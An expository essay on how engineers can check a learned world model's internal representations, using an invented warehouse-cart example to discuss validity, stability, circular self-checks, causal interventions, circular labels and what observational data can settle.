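# Verifying a learned model's internal representations before it acts on the world

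## What it means for an internal representation to be valid

A learned model that drives a vehicle or moves a robot arm relies on an internal representation of its surroundings, which is a pattern of activity inside the model that carries information about something outside it. The pattern forms during training, as the model learns to predict or to control, and no engineer specifies what each part of it stands for. If the pattern is wrong, the actions that depend on it can go wrong too. The usual test is to let the model act and watch what happens. Verifying the representation beforehand means gathering evidence before anyone decides to let the model act, which first requires stating what a correct representation would be.

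### The warehouse cart

A motorised cart might carry crates from shelves to packing stations in aisles it shares with people. It has a camera, a laser scanner that measures distances, and counters on its wheels. Ten times a second, a neural network receives their readings and sends a command for speed, steering and braking. No single reading gives the weight of the crates, and two aisles can look alike to the scanner, so the network has to combine readings over time into a running summary. This summary is its *latent state*, a model's internal representation of the current condition of its environment. Here, it must include the cart's position, heading and load.

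The *world model* is the part of the network, explicit or implicit, that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. Given the latent state and a command to brake, it predicts where the cart will be in two seconds. The *policy* is the rule the model uses to choose actions from what it has observed. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a policy as part of the world model only where the policy explicitly predicts future states or outcomes. *Environmental feedback* is what a deployed model observes as a result of its own actions, such as the scanner reading after the cart has braked.

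The load matters because it changes the stopping distance. Suppose an empty cart weighs 200 kg, carries up to 600 kg, and has brakes that supply at most 900 newtons whatever the load. Its stopping distance in metres is then the total mass in kilograms times the square of the speed in metres per second, divided by 1,800. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart needs 25 cm to stop when empty and 1 metre when fully loaded, or 1.25 mm for every kilogram of total mass. These numbers are invented but ordinary. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) lists commercial machines with payloads from tens of kilograms to over a tonne, speeds of about 1.5 to 2 metres per second and, for two of them, positioning accuracy of 20 mm and 11 mm.

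### Matching, responding, being used

An internal representation is *valid* when it matches the features of the world that matter for a stated use, changes correctly in response to actions, and is what the model's outputs depend on. A cart model can fail any one of these conditions and still predict ordinary driving records well.

Suppose the load entry in the latent state sticks at 300 kg. The rest of the network would compute the right stopping distance for any load it was given, and the policy plans with that distance. In everyday driving, a speed controller applies whatever force is needed to slow the cart gently, so full and empty carts follow nearly the same path and the model predicts both closely. But when a fully loaded cart has to brake as hard as it can, the model predicts a stop in 62.5 cm and the cart travels a metre.

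Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the matching requirement an exact form, with a robot vacuum cleaner as their example. One function, φ, takes the real living room to the robot's place on a floor plan. A second route to the floor plan runs through the machine: the camera (α) observes the room, the network's early layers (f₁) turn the image into internal activity, and a readout (g) turns the activity into a place on the plan. The network contains a model of the room if both routes arrive at the same place:

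φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The readout has to be simple, often just a weighted sum, because a complicated one could do the computation that the network is supposed to have done.

A representation can correlate with the world and still not be valid. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a person in prism glasses that flip the visual image. The flipped visual state carries as much information about where objects are as a normal one does, but the wearer still reaches left for something on the right. A cart whose internal map was a mirror image of the warehouse would make the same kind of error, unless the rest of the network also read the map in mirror image. Validity therefore depends on whether the representation, as the rest of the network reads it, matches the world.

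Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. For a cart they are half the problem. Suppose the training records come from human drivers who always slow down near the end of an aisle. A network can learn that carts slow down there and forecast exactly that, whatever command it receives. Its position and load are right at every moment and the policy does consult the forecasts, but a command to hold full speed yields a forecast of a cart slowing down. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, write down what such a network has learned:

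T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of reaching state s′ from state s under action a, and π(a | s) is how often the drivers in the records chose that action in that state. The left side does not depend on the action. It averages outcomes over the drivers' habits, and where they nearly always did the same thing, it fits the records about as well as T does. Ordinary training does little to discourage a model from learning this average. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that training measures the error only under the recorded action, while planning compares several candidate actions.

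Nam and colleagues found the problem in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a target position. In the expert recordings, an agent far from the block almost always heads towards it. A world model trained on those recordings did badly on a variant where the agent has to avoid the block, although every position and movement in the variant was familiar on its own.

Scores on recorded data can also hide the opposite case, a network that depends heavily on the action. In *Does the Action Matter?*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) tested networks that forecast labelled street scenes about half a second ahead from earlier frames and the action, meaning the car's speed and turning rate. On one set of recordings, a network with no action input scored 57.0 out of 100 for overlap with the true scene. Adding the action raised the score to 59.5, but replacing it with the action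 from a different drive lowered the score to 36.3. The 23-point drop shows that the forecast depends heavily on the action, which the 2.5-point gain barely indicated. It doesn't show whether the forecast changes by the right amount for commands that no driver in the recordings gave.

The model must also use the representation to make its forecasts. Suppose the latent state holds the right position and load and updates both correctly, but the stopping forecast is a one-metre figure memorised elsewhere in the network. That figure fits the records because every hard stop in them happened with a full load. An inspector who reads the load out of the latent state finds it correct and is reassured. But the empty cart still plans for a stop four times too long, and would do so even if the load entry were nonsense. Li and colleagues describe the general case, a network in which one part of the internal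 activity contains the model of the world and the later layers read only the other part.

Experiments on small networks show that a signal can be readable from a network's activity yet have little effect on its behaviour. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), networks that process nested brackets carried readable signals for the depth of nesting, but removing the directions that carried those signals had almost no effect on behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same result in image models that count objects. It also reports the reverse in the middle layers, where replacing activity changed the answer even though the count was hard to read from that activity.

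*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme, sorting world models into plausible, controllable and actionable. The first two correspond roughly to matching and to responding correctly. An actionable model has to improve a measured outcome, such as task success, over the same system without it. Requiring only that the outputs depend on the representation is a weaker demand, and an inspector can check it on a cart that has never left the workshop.

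### Stability

A valid internal representation can become wrong within days. A representation is *stable* if it keeps its meaning across contexts, over time and after further training.

Suppose drinks sit in aisle 7 and paper goods in aisle 3. During training, the network learns to predict a crate's weight to within 40 kg from the aisle it came from, and the network's load entry comes to depend on the aisle. The entry is valid for now because it is close enough to the truth, it changes when the cart picks something up, and the policy uses it for braking. In November the warehouse rearranges its stock for the holidays and the drinks move to aisle 3. The activity that used to accompany an 80 kg crate now accompanies a 500 kg one, although nothing inside the network has changed. Li and colleagues call a representation that holds only for some states of the world a local world model, and they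 speculate that general-purpose systems contain nothing better.

A representation can also become inaccurate through ordinary use. Tyres wear, and they flatten under load. If the true rolling radius is one per cent smaller than the value the network uses to convert wheel turns into distance, its position estimate drifts by 10 mm for every metre travelled until the laser scanner corrects it. Retraining can make a readout fail even when the representation is still correct. After an engineer retrains the network for a new loading dock, it may represent the load with a different pattern of activity, and a readout built for the old pattern then gives meaningless output.

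### Accuracy, success and readability

Good predictions on records are evidence for validity, but the evidence is weak when the records contain few hard stops and few unusual commands. Even a lookup table can predict perfectly. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise holds that, for AI systems in general, a developer has to demonstrate validity for the claim and use at issue and cannot infer it from predictive performance alone.

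Task success is even weaker evidence that a representation is valid, because it depends on the whole system and the conditions it happened to meet. A cart whose latent state has the wrong value for its load may still deliver every crate for a year because it drives slowly, or because a separate safety scanner cuts the power whenever someone steps close. A cart may also fail despite an excellent latent state because its policy picks bad routes.

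A representation can be valid without being readable by people. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that a compact latent model may work well for control and yet be hard to inspect for physical plausibility. The load, for example, might be encoded across 200 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Baker and colleagues use the retina to explain that whether a format is usable depends on the reader. The retina's signals contain an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could find it. A readable state takes less work to check, but it can still be wrong, as when a dashboard shows a clear but incorrect figure for the load.

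### Valid for what

Engineers who validate simulations have long treated validity as relative to a purpose. In *Validation and Verification of Simulation Models* (2004), Sargent asks developers to name the variables of interest, the accuracy each one needs, and the conditions under which the model must hold, with the variables and accuracy set before model development starts or very early in it. A model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. The US National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) gives an example in which researchers have timed a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball over drops of up to 60 metres and want to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres. If an error of two seconds is acceptable, even rough guesses at gravity and air resistance might be enough. A tighter tolerance requires the measurements, which,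 interpreted cautiously, apply only to the three balls and the heights tested.

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should refer to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that an attribution tied to one task is much less general, and so explains less about the system. That seems right for someone who wants to understand a network. Someone deciding whether to release a cart into one building has a narrower question, but a verdict about hauling crates gives little support if the same cart is later given a different job.

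Relativity to a use also means that a representation may leave things out. Two hundred kilograms of books and two hundred kilograms of tins stop in the same distance, and the cart can treat them as one load. The strict version of this idea is *bisimulation*, which Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, take as their starting point. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group if, for every action a and every group C,

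R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a)

R is the immediate reward, a score for how well things are going, and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the action leads into group C. A planner given only the groups can still find the best course of action. The condition on P rules out merging states that look alike now but behave differently later. Carts with 90 and 20 per cent battery charge brake identically now, but the one with 20 per cent will run out of charge in the afternoon. The difference matters for planning the day's deliveries but not for choosing when to brake.

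Which distinctions matter also depends on the available actions. Huang and colleagues compare two drivers. One plans in single turns and has to keep track of the lane, while the other's only decision is "drive to the grocery store", which requires knowing roughly which part of the city they are in. Likewise, a cart model that only picked routes and left braking to a separate controller might not need to represent the load, but this one commands the brakes itself.

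Exact equality is too strict a requirement for a real cart, since stopping distances at 200 kg and 210 kg already differ by 12.5 mm. A tolerance relaxes the requirement, but errors too small to matter in one prediction can build up over a *rollout*, a chain in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. A tolerance is therefore of little use without a time horizon.

### The cart's claim

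The claim's tolerances for load, position and heading are based on what the warehouse can accept, which is a stop up to 100 mm from the planned point. A load error of 50 kg shifts a full-force stop by 62.5 mm, and a position error of 30 mm brings the total to 92.5 mm. A heading error of one degree puts the cart 52 mm to the side after three metres, the farthest it can travel in two seconds, and the same position error brings that total to 82 mm.

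| Item | The claim for the cart |
|---|---|
| Use | Choosing speed, steering and braking in one named warehouse, so that the cart stops within 100 mm of the planned point |
| Variables and tolerances | Position within 30 mm; heading within 1 degree; load within 50 kg |
| Response to actions | For every command sequence the controller permits (speeds up to 1.5 m/s, braking up to full force, turns up to 45 degrees a second), the predicted position is within 100 mm along the path and 100 mm to the side |
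| Dependence of outputs | Raising the load in the latent state by 300 kg, with all else equal, lengthens the predicted full-force stop from 1.5 m/s by 375 mm, give or take 60 mm, and the policy brakes correspondingly earlier |
| Conditions | Dry, level concrete; loads of 0 to 600 kg, secured and stacked no higher than 1.5 m; tyres within their wear limit; any arrangement of stock on the shelves |
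| Time horizon | Predictions two seconds ahead; tracking through an eight-hour shift with no manual reset |
| Frequency | The tolerances hold in at least 999 of every 1,000 two-second stretches, counted separately for empty, half-full and full carts |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or on any retraining, new type of tyre or new floor surface |

Counting each load separately prevents a thousand easy trips with an empty cart from obscuring a few bad ones with a full cart. The phrase "any arrangement of stock" excludes the network that infers weight from the aisle, however well it does before November. By Sargent's standard, a model is invalid if its accuracy falls short in even one set of conditions, and success in many sets does not guarantee success in the rest. This matters most for the row on actions, which covers every command the controller permits, because the drivers who produced the records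 used only a small share of those commands.

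## Why checking a model before it acts can go in a circle

The surest way to learn what happens under commands that no driver gave is to let the cart give them, but the check is supposed to come before that. Four premises set out the difficulty:

1. Validating the representation takes feedback, meaning observations of whether its predictions come true.
2. Interpreting feedback takes the representation, because a sensor reading is informative only in the light of what the model already represents about its position, load and surroundings.
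3. Feedback comes only from acting.
4. The model should not act until someone has validated its representation.

If all four hold, nobody can ever validate the model. But they combine two separate problems. The first is timing, because the evidence arrives after the decision it should inform. A developer can ease that by letting the cart drive slowly around an empty hall. The second is interpretation, because the cart reads the evidence using the same assumptions it is meant to test, and this would persist through years of driving. For example, the cart whose worn tyres make its assumed wheel radius one per cent too large might be told to travel a metre with nothing in range of its laser scanner. It counts wheel turns until its conversion gives one metre, and stops. When it checks the distance with the same counters and the same conversion, it gets one metre again, although it has travelled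 only 99 cm. Repeating the check would not reveal the error, but a tape measure would show it on the first run.

### Representations that get their content from action

Some philosophers would say that there is nothing to check before a system acts. Bickhard, in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, argues against "encodingism", the assumption that representations are fundamentally codes that stand for things. Morse code gets its meaning from the alphabet, but a system made only of codes has no source of meaning. Bickhard's alternative, *interactivism*, starts with what an organism can do. An internal state indicates that an interaction is possible, for example that a step forward will meet firm ground. The indication is true or false, and an organism that steps and sinks detects the error itself. Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, extends this into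 a wider account of how anything in nature comes to be right or wrong. *Enactivism*, a related family of views, treats cognition as something an organism does with its surroundings and gives internal representations little or no role in it.

Even if interactivism is true, a cart trained only on records can be wrong about its load before it drives, although a strict reading implies that until then it holds only codes whose meaning its engineers supply. An indication can be false before anyone acts on it, and acting is how the organism finds out. Validity for the cart is also a weaker requirement than Bickhard's, since the pattern of activity doesn't have to mean anything to the cart.

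Interactivism is more convincing as a claim about learners, because a system that cannot detect its own errors cannot correct them. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, made this an engineering principle: an AI system can build and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. The chess computer Deep Blue verified each candidate move by searching the positions that followed, but it never assessed its formula for scoring positions, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring. Sutton adds that planning systems almost never verify their assumptions about the effects of actions, and this is the part of the cart's model that the records cover worst. But he grants that people can do the checking instead, as long as the system stays small enough for them to monitor and understand, and a claim about three variables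 in one building is well within that limit.

Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, describes this circularity in an ordinary robotics problem. A robot that maps a building as it moves needs to know its position to draw the map, but it needs the map to work out its position. The two estimates can converge only if the robot assumes, among other things, that the building stays reasonably consistent and that its motor commands are what it takes them to be. If someone systematically rearranged the commands, the robot could not, even in principle, distinguish the result from a correspondingly rearranged world.

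A cart with crossed steering wires and a mirror-image map would pass every test it could run on itself. It would even reach its targets, because the two errors cancel. If a mechanic then fixed the wires, the cart would turn the wrong way, because its map would still be mirrored. Anyone who compared the command log with the cart's movements before the repair would have found the fault quickly.

Windridge's own proposal relies on action. A robot tries random movements and builds its categories around the differences they make. Once it has formed the category "container", it can test that category by trying to put things inside other things. Windridge also argues that a brain connected from birth only to a video camera would never learn to divide the world into objects. If so, models trained only on video should be checked more closely. But the argument is about a learner that has to revise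 its own categories without help. It doesn't rule out an outsider testing whether the things the model classes as containers can hold anything.

### Experiments that cannot fail

Outsiders can go in a circle too. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this happens with *causal models*. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a rule for each variable that sets its probabilities given the values of its direct causes. An *intervention* in the model replaces the rules for one or more variables and leaves the other rules unchanged. This is a mathematical operation, so when somebody takes a physical action in a laboratory or a warehouse, somebody has to decide which intervention, if any, that action carries out.

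In one example, a researcher named Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, that tend to rise and fall together. His data fit "A causes B" exactly as well as "B causes A". Another researcher, Sofia, is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution, with an average of 0. On Omar's first attempt, B still varies, so Sofia tells him to try again. On the second, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and she objects that he also intervened on A. On the third, B is always 5 and A keeps its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

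Sofia could hardly have been wrong, because she accepted an attempt only if A stayed the same. A colleague convinced that B causes A would predict from the same data that setting B to 5 moves the average of A to 2.5. Using Sofia's method, that colleague could reject Omar's third attempt and wait for one that fits the prediction.

Written out, Sofia's rule looks reasonable. An action counts as a given intervention if it meets three conditions:

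- Each targeted variable gets the distribution that the intervention prescribes, given its causes.
- Every other variable keeps the distribution that the model assigns to it, given its causes.
- The action creates no dependencies between variables beyond those that the diagram allows.

This is just the model's own definition of an intervention, applied to the world. Write P_a for the actual distribution of the variables under action a, and M_d for the distribution that the model predicts under intervention d. A model is *interventionally valid* if its predictions hold for every action that counts as one of its interventions:

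if a counts as d, then P_a = M_d

The three conditions together fix the whole joint distribution, so under Sofia's rule a counts as d exactly when P_a = M_d. The requirement is then true by definition, so every causal model that fits the passively recorded data is interventionally valid, whichever way its arrows point, and no experiment can refute it.

A better rule for what counts is hard to find. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that seem sensible:

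1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. If an action counts as two interventions, the model predicts the same distribution for both.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies the diagram does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

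They prove that any rule meeting all four conditions coincides with Sofia's for every action that changes the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as intervention d but its outcome differs from the prediction for d. The outcome must be consistent with the diagram, or the action would not count as any intervention. So the predicted outcome of some intervention b, perhaps one that replaces every rule at once, is exactly the one observed. Adding b to the list cannot change whether the action counts as d. But the action now also counts as b, since the outcome matches, so b and d must have the same predicted distribution. This contradicts the assumption that the outcome differs from the prediction for d, so any action that counts as d must have the outcome predicted for d.

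Any rule that lets experiments refute a model must drop at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues work through five such rules, and three of them show the range.

| What counts as an intervention | What the rule gives up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Only actions that set the targeted variables regardless of their causes | An action can match a modelled intervention exactly and still not count as it | An action that sets one variable outright and alters how another responds to its causes |
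| Any action that changes the targeted variables as prescribed, whatever it does to the rest | One action can count as two interventions with different predictions | An action that alters several variables at once |
| Only the simplest actions that satisfy the previous rule | Both of the above | A simplest action whose outcome differs from the prediction |

The choice of rule affects whether a result can refute the model, as an example about cholesterol shows. Suppose one kind of cholesterol promotes heart disease and another protects against it, but the model contains only the total. In the paper's stylised numbers, the model predicts that raising the average total by 1 raises a disease score by 0.5, but an action that raises only the harmful kind by 1 raises the score by 2. Under either of the first two rules in the table, that result refutes the model. Under Sofia's rule, a defender of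 the model can reply that the action must also have interfered with the heart.

The first two rules can be too strict, because if enough actions are available, one will refute even a sensible model. Preferring simple actions is meant to address this. If volunteers in a smoking study also start exercising hard to offset the harm, they have not made the simplest change that includes smoking, and the study no longer isolates smoking's effect. But someone has to supply the measure of simplicity from outside the model, and in one of the paper's examples the same model passes under one measure and fails under another.

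In the cart example, suppose an engineer tests the prediction for 300 extra kilograms by strapping a half-full water tank to the deck. The cart overshoots, and a developer replies that the sloshing water changed more than the load. The developer may be right, but if developers can give that reply after every failed test, no test can show that the prediction is wrong. Writing down beforehand what counts as adding 300 kg, such as weighed steel plates bolted to the centre of the deck, prevents this. The claim about the cart partly does this by requiring secured loads stacked no higher than 1.5 metres, though people could still dispute whether a strapped-down tank qualifies.

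Tests that change the network's internal state can be circular in the same way. Suppose an inspector edits the latent state to raise the load, which the cart's claim predicts will lengthen the forecast stop. If the inspector discards every edit that doesn't lengthen it, reasoning that the edit must not have changed the load cleanly, the inspector is repeating Sofia's method. Better data don't remove the need for a fixed rule, because a representation can be identifiable from the data and still give wrong predictions for actions the data don't cover.

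### Labels computed from the inputs

A check can also be circular because of how the correct answers were produced. In lecture slides on validity, Riezler and Hagmann start from a definition in psychology, under which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. For machine learning, they add a criterion of non-circularity, which requires that a measurement not presuppose what it is supposed to measure. The criterion fails when a fixed formula produces the correct answers and the model's inputs include the quantities in that formula, in which case training recovers only the formula.

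Riezler and Hagmann's medical example is a liver function score that doctors read off from bilirubin, a substance in the blood. A level up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre scores 0, a level up to 1.9 scores 1, and so on to 4. A network that receives the bilirubin level can predict the score perfectly by learning only these five intervals, but it will be of little use where nobody has measured bilirubin. The score is part of the standard definition of sepsis, and of 22 studies on predicting sepsis by machine learning, all but one used deterministic rules of this kind to define the correct answers. These studies are not necessarily all circular, since that depends on the inputs. But Riezler and Hagmann warn that forecasting has the same problem, because a patient's bilirubin today largely predicts tomorrow's, especially if someone filled gaps in the records by copying the last value forward.

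They also describe a way to detect the fault in a finished model without seeing its training data. An inspector who knows the suspect formula fits simple, readable models to the network's predictions, using different subsets of the inputs. The signs of circularity are that a small subset reproduces the predictions almost perfectly and that adding the other inputs contributes nothing. In their example, a search engine for related patents, citations between patents had supplied the correct answers and were also among the inputs. Three citation indicators accounted for 100 per cent of the fit, and the measures of textual similarity, which were the point of the exercise, added nothing.

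The cart could easily acquire this fault. Suppose nobody weighed the crates in the training records, and the engineers calculated each load from the cart's acceleration and the motor force listed on the data sheet. The network receives the same wheel counts and commands, so it can match the calculated loads almost exactly, even on held-out records. Now suppose the motor delivers ten per cent less force than listed. For a fully loaded cart of 800 kg, the formula gives 889 kg, which is 89 kg too high. The full-force stopping distance calculated from that load at 1.5 metres per second is 1.11 metres, when the cart needs only 1 metre. Both errors exceed the claim's tolerances, but the test on held-out records would not detect them because it compares the network's output with the same faulty calculation. A platform scale would expose the fault because it does not use the motor.

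### A theorem that starts from competence

Checking would be much easier if competent behaviour guaranteed an accurate model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that it does, in a restricted setting. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any n above 1, the agent's policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ with

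|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof shows how to extract the estimate. An examiner picks a state, an action and an outcome, such as a hard stop on dusty concrete that ends in a skid. The examiner then gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: move left first and then skid at most k times in a fixed number of stops, or move right first and then skid more than k times. The first move shows which option the agent is pursuing. As the examiner raises k from zero, a good agent switches from right to left near the median number of skids. Dividing the value of k at the switch by the number of stops gives an estimate of the probability of a skid. The examiner only has to ask for the first move under each goal, so the agent never has to act.

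The result can be imprecise for unlikely transitions. With goals of depth 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1. For a transition with probability 0.5, the bound on the estimate's error is √(0.5 / 44.1), or about 0.11. For one with probability 0.01, it is √(0.0198 / 44.1), or about 0.021, twice the probability. A policy that meets the competence condition could therefore yield an estimate of zero for that transition.

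In the recipe, each attempt uses two sub-goals, so a depth of 50 allows only 24 attempts. An event with a one per cent chance has a 79 per cent chance of not occurring in 24 attempts, so an agent that has the right probability and an agent that treats the event as impossible both choose "none". In the cart example, the claim concerns failures with a chance of about one in a thousand. For such events, the error bound at depth 50 is nearly seven times the probability itself, and reducing it to half the probability would take goals with about 8,900 sub-goals.

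Richens and colleagues tested a simplified recipe in artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recipe still recovered usable models from the better-trained ones. After 10,000 training steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. After 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Deeper goals showed more precisely what an agent had learned, but the poorly trained agents had learned something inaccurate, so their error stayed high.

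The theorem is hard to use in a release decision because it assumes that the agent succeeds at long tasks in the environment in question, which has yet to be shown for a new cart. Measuring the cart's success rate in the warehouse means letting it act there. Measuring it in a simulator establishes, by the same theorem, that the policy contains a model of the simulator. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent only according to its own world model. Their procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. If a cart's load entry sticks at 300 kg, the cart could plan flawlessly on that assumption, and the procedure would recover a model in which every load is 300 kg.

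The paper also warns about experiments in which researchers alter a network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour adapts as if the world had changed. Expecting sensible adaptation already assumes that the agent performs well under such changes, which is close to assuming that it has a causal model. Using the adaptation to prove that it has one therefore risks circular reasoning.

The theorem is more useful for disproving a policy's competence. An engineer can extract the policy's probability that the cart will skid by asking it for first moves, and measure the real frequency separately with a remotely driven cart and a tape measure. If the two differ by more than the bound allows, the policy cannot be as competent as its developers believe, and the engineer has found this out without letting it act. Agreement between the two proves much less. The method also doesn't work for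 agents that pursue only immediate results, since Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of that kind need not encode any transition probabilities.

They leave open what happens when the agent cannot observe everything, and the cart cannot observe its load directly. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) covers a version of this case in which a hidden condition stays fixed throughout a run. For example, an empty cart and a full cart might reach the same spot at the same speed, where the full one has to brake now and the empty one should carry on. A policy that does nearly as well as possible with both loads must reach that spot with different memory contents for each. By the paper's theorem, if practically every good run passes through the spot, delay loses almost no points and the wrong choice loses ten, then a policy within one point of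 the best must have memory distributions for the two loads that differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. So competence again implies that the network represents the load in some form, but again someone must first establish that the policy is competent.

### Learners that settle on errors

So far the model has stayed fixed during the check, but a model that keeps learning from its own actions can strengthen its errors. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that receives some faithful feedback and some systematically misleading feedback, with no label to tell them apart. A single misleading observation looks just like a rare but true one, and the learner's beliefs influence which observations it gets next. In some such situations, a learner that relies only on immediate signals such as reward or prediction error settles on false beliefs.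 It may be stable and even perform well, and only outside information about which feedback was reliable can correct it.

A curtain of plastic strips across an aisle could cause this problem for the cart. The strips reflect the laser much as a wall does, so the cart represents the curtain as a wall and plans its routes around it. It then collects no readings from beyond the curtain, and its deliveries still arrive on time by the longer route. Every day adds to a record in which treating the curtain as a wall has never caused a problem. A person can show that it isn't a wall by walking through it.

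Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this picture unevenly. The researchers trained a small classifier for 20,000 steps and gave it wrong labels for two of its ten classes during the first 6,000. Its accuracy recovered to about 98 per cent, but its uncertainty about its answers, which had dropped during the mislabelled phase, stayed low. They interpret this as lasting distortion that the accuracy score doesn't show. But low uncertainty is also normal in a classifier that has trained for a long time on good labels, so it is weak evidence that anything was still wrong.

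Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a second process that tracks how steadily the learner's behaviour changes and gives less weight to experiences that seem to unsettle it. In a simulated running task where random values sometimes replaced the true reward, it raised the average score from 805 to 854, a gain smaller than the spread between runs, and the worst score from 383 to 634. When the false rewards occurred only in certain states, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914. But the second process uses only evidence from inside the learner, so it would miss a curtain that looks like a wall every time, because that would not unsettle the cart's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it would suffice against an adversary who adapts to it.

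### Evidence that the model does not have

The main reply to the circularity argument is that developers have evidence about the world that the model lacks. Interpreting feedback takes some representation of the world, but it need not be the one under test. An engineer can interpret a stopping test with a tape measure, a platform scale and a floor plan. Feedback also need not come from the model's own actions, because other people's actions show what happens when a heavy cart brakes hard. Developers can therefore check the model without going in a circle, although a cart left to itself still cannot, because it has no independent way to measure the result.

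The engineer's instruments also rest on assumptions, and a scale may be out of adjustment. But an error in the scale would have to match the network's error to hide it. The wheel counters hid the wrong radius because the same conversion was used to set the distance and to check it. A scale that reads 20 kg high and a motor that is ten per cent weak have no common cause, and the engineer can test the scale with a known weight. The engineer can judge any piece of evidence by asking whether a fault in the model, or in its training data, could also have distorted that evidence.

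A more serious limit is that the drivers' records cover only the situations the drivers' actions led to. The policy will choose its own actions, which can lead to different situations. For example, the records contain no fast approaches to the ends of aisles. Engineers can stage some with a remotely driven cart, but only if someone thinks of it. Some evidence isn't available until the model acts, including how the people in the aisles come to behave around it.

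The reply is weakest where the model has learned something its examiners do not know. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment better than its supervisor does, and suggest that extracting its world model could help. The extracted model gives the supervisor something definite to examine, but the supervisor still cannot tell from it whether an unfamiliar prediction is correct. Suppose the cart slows down over one stretch of floor because the network has detected a loosening concrete slab from faint irregularities in the wheel counts. An inspector whose floor plan shows sound concrete would record a fault in the model, and would have to lift the slab to find out that the model was right.

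## Deciding what data alone can settle

Some questions about the cart stay open however many driving records its engineers collect. Two models of the warehouse can fit every record equally well and still predict different outcomes when someone brakes hard where no driver ever did. No test that uses only those records can distinguish between them. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data, given stated assumptions, leave only one answer up to harmless relabelling, such as a change of units. Engineers can often check identifiability on paper, before running any test, by trying to write down a rival model that fits all the data but violates the claim.

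### A warning light with three explanations

Suppose engineers divide a cart's driving records into ten-second periods and find that a warning light is on in 20 per cent of them. The cart stops in 90 per cent of the periods with the light on and in 5 per cent of the others. The light may cause the stops, because the controller usually brakes when it comes on. A hidden fault, such as an overheating motor, may cause both. Or stopping may switch on the light. With the right probabilities, each explanation would produce these same percentages. Another million periods would make the percentages more exact but would not help the engineers choose among the explanations.

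The explanations differ over what happens when a mechanic intervenes:

| Explanation | Chance of a stop if the mechanic switches the light on | Chance that the light is on if the mechanic forces a stop |
|---|---|---|
| The light causes the stop | 90% | 20% |
| A hidden fault causes both | 22% | 20% |
| The stop causes the light | 22% | 82% |

If a fault causes both the light and the stops, a light that the mechanic has switched on gives no information about the fault, so the cart stops at its base rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. The 82 per cent is the share of recorded stops that had the light on, 1,800 out of 2,200. Switching the light on shows whether it causes stops. If it doesn't, forcing a stop shows whether stops turn the light on.

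The driving records are *observational data*, collected without anyone deliberately varying the actions. The mechanic produces *interventional data* by deliberately changing something and recording the result. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a similar rival for tasks with many successive decisions. It also cites the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which shows that observational data leave questions about interventions unanswered for almost all causal models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that the theorem also covers counterfactual questions, such as whether a cart that hit a shelf would have missed it with a lighter load.

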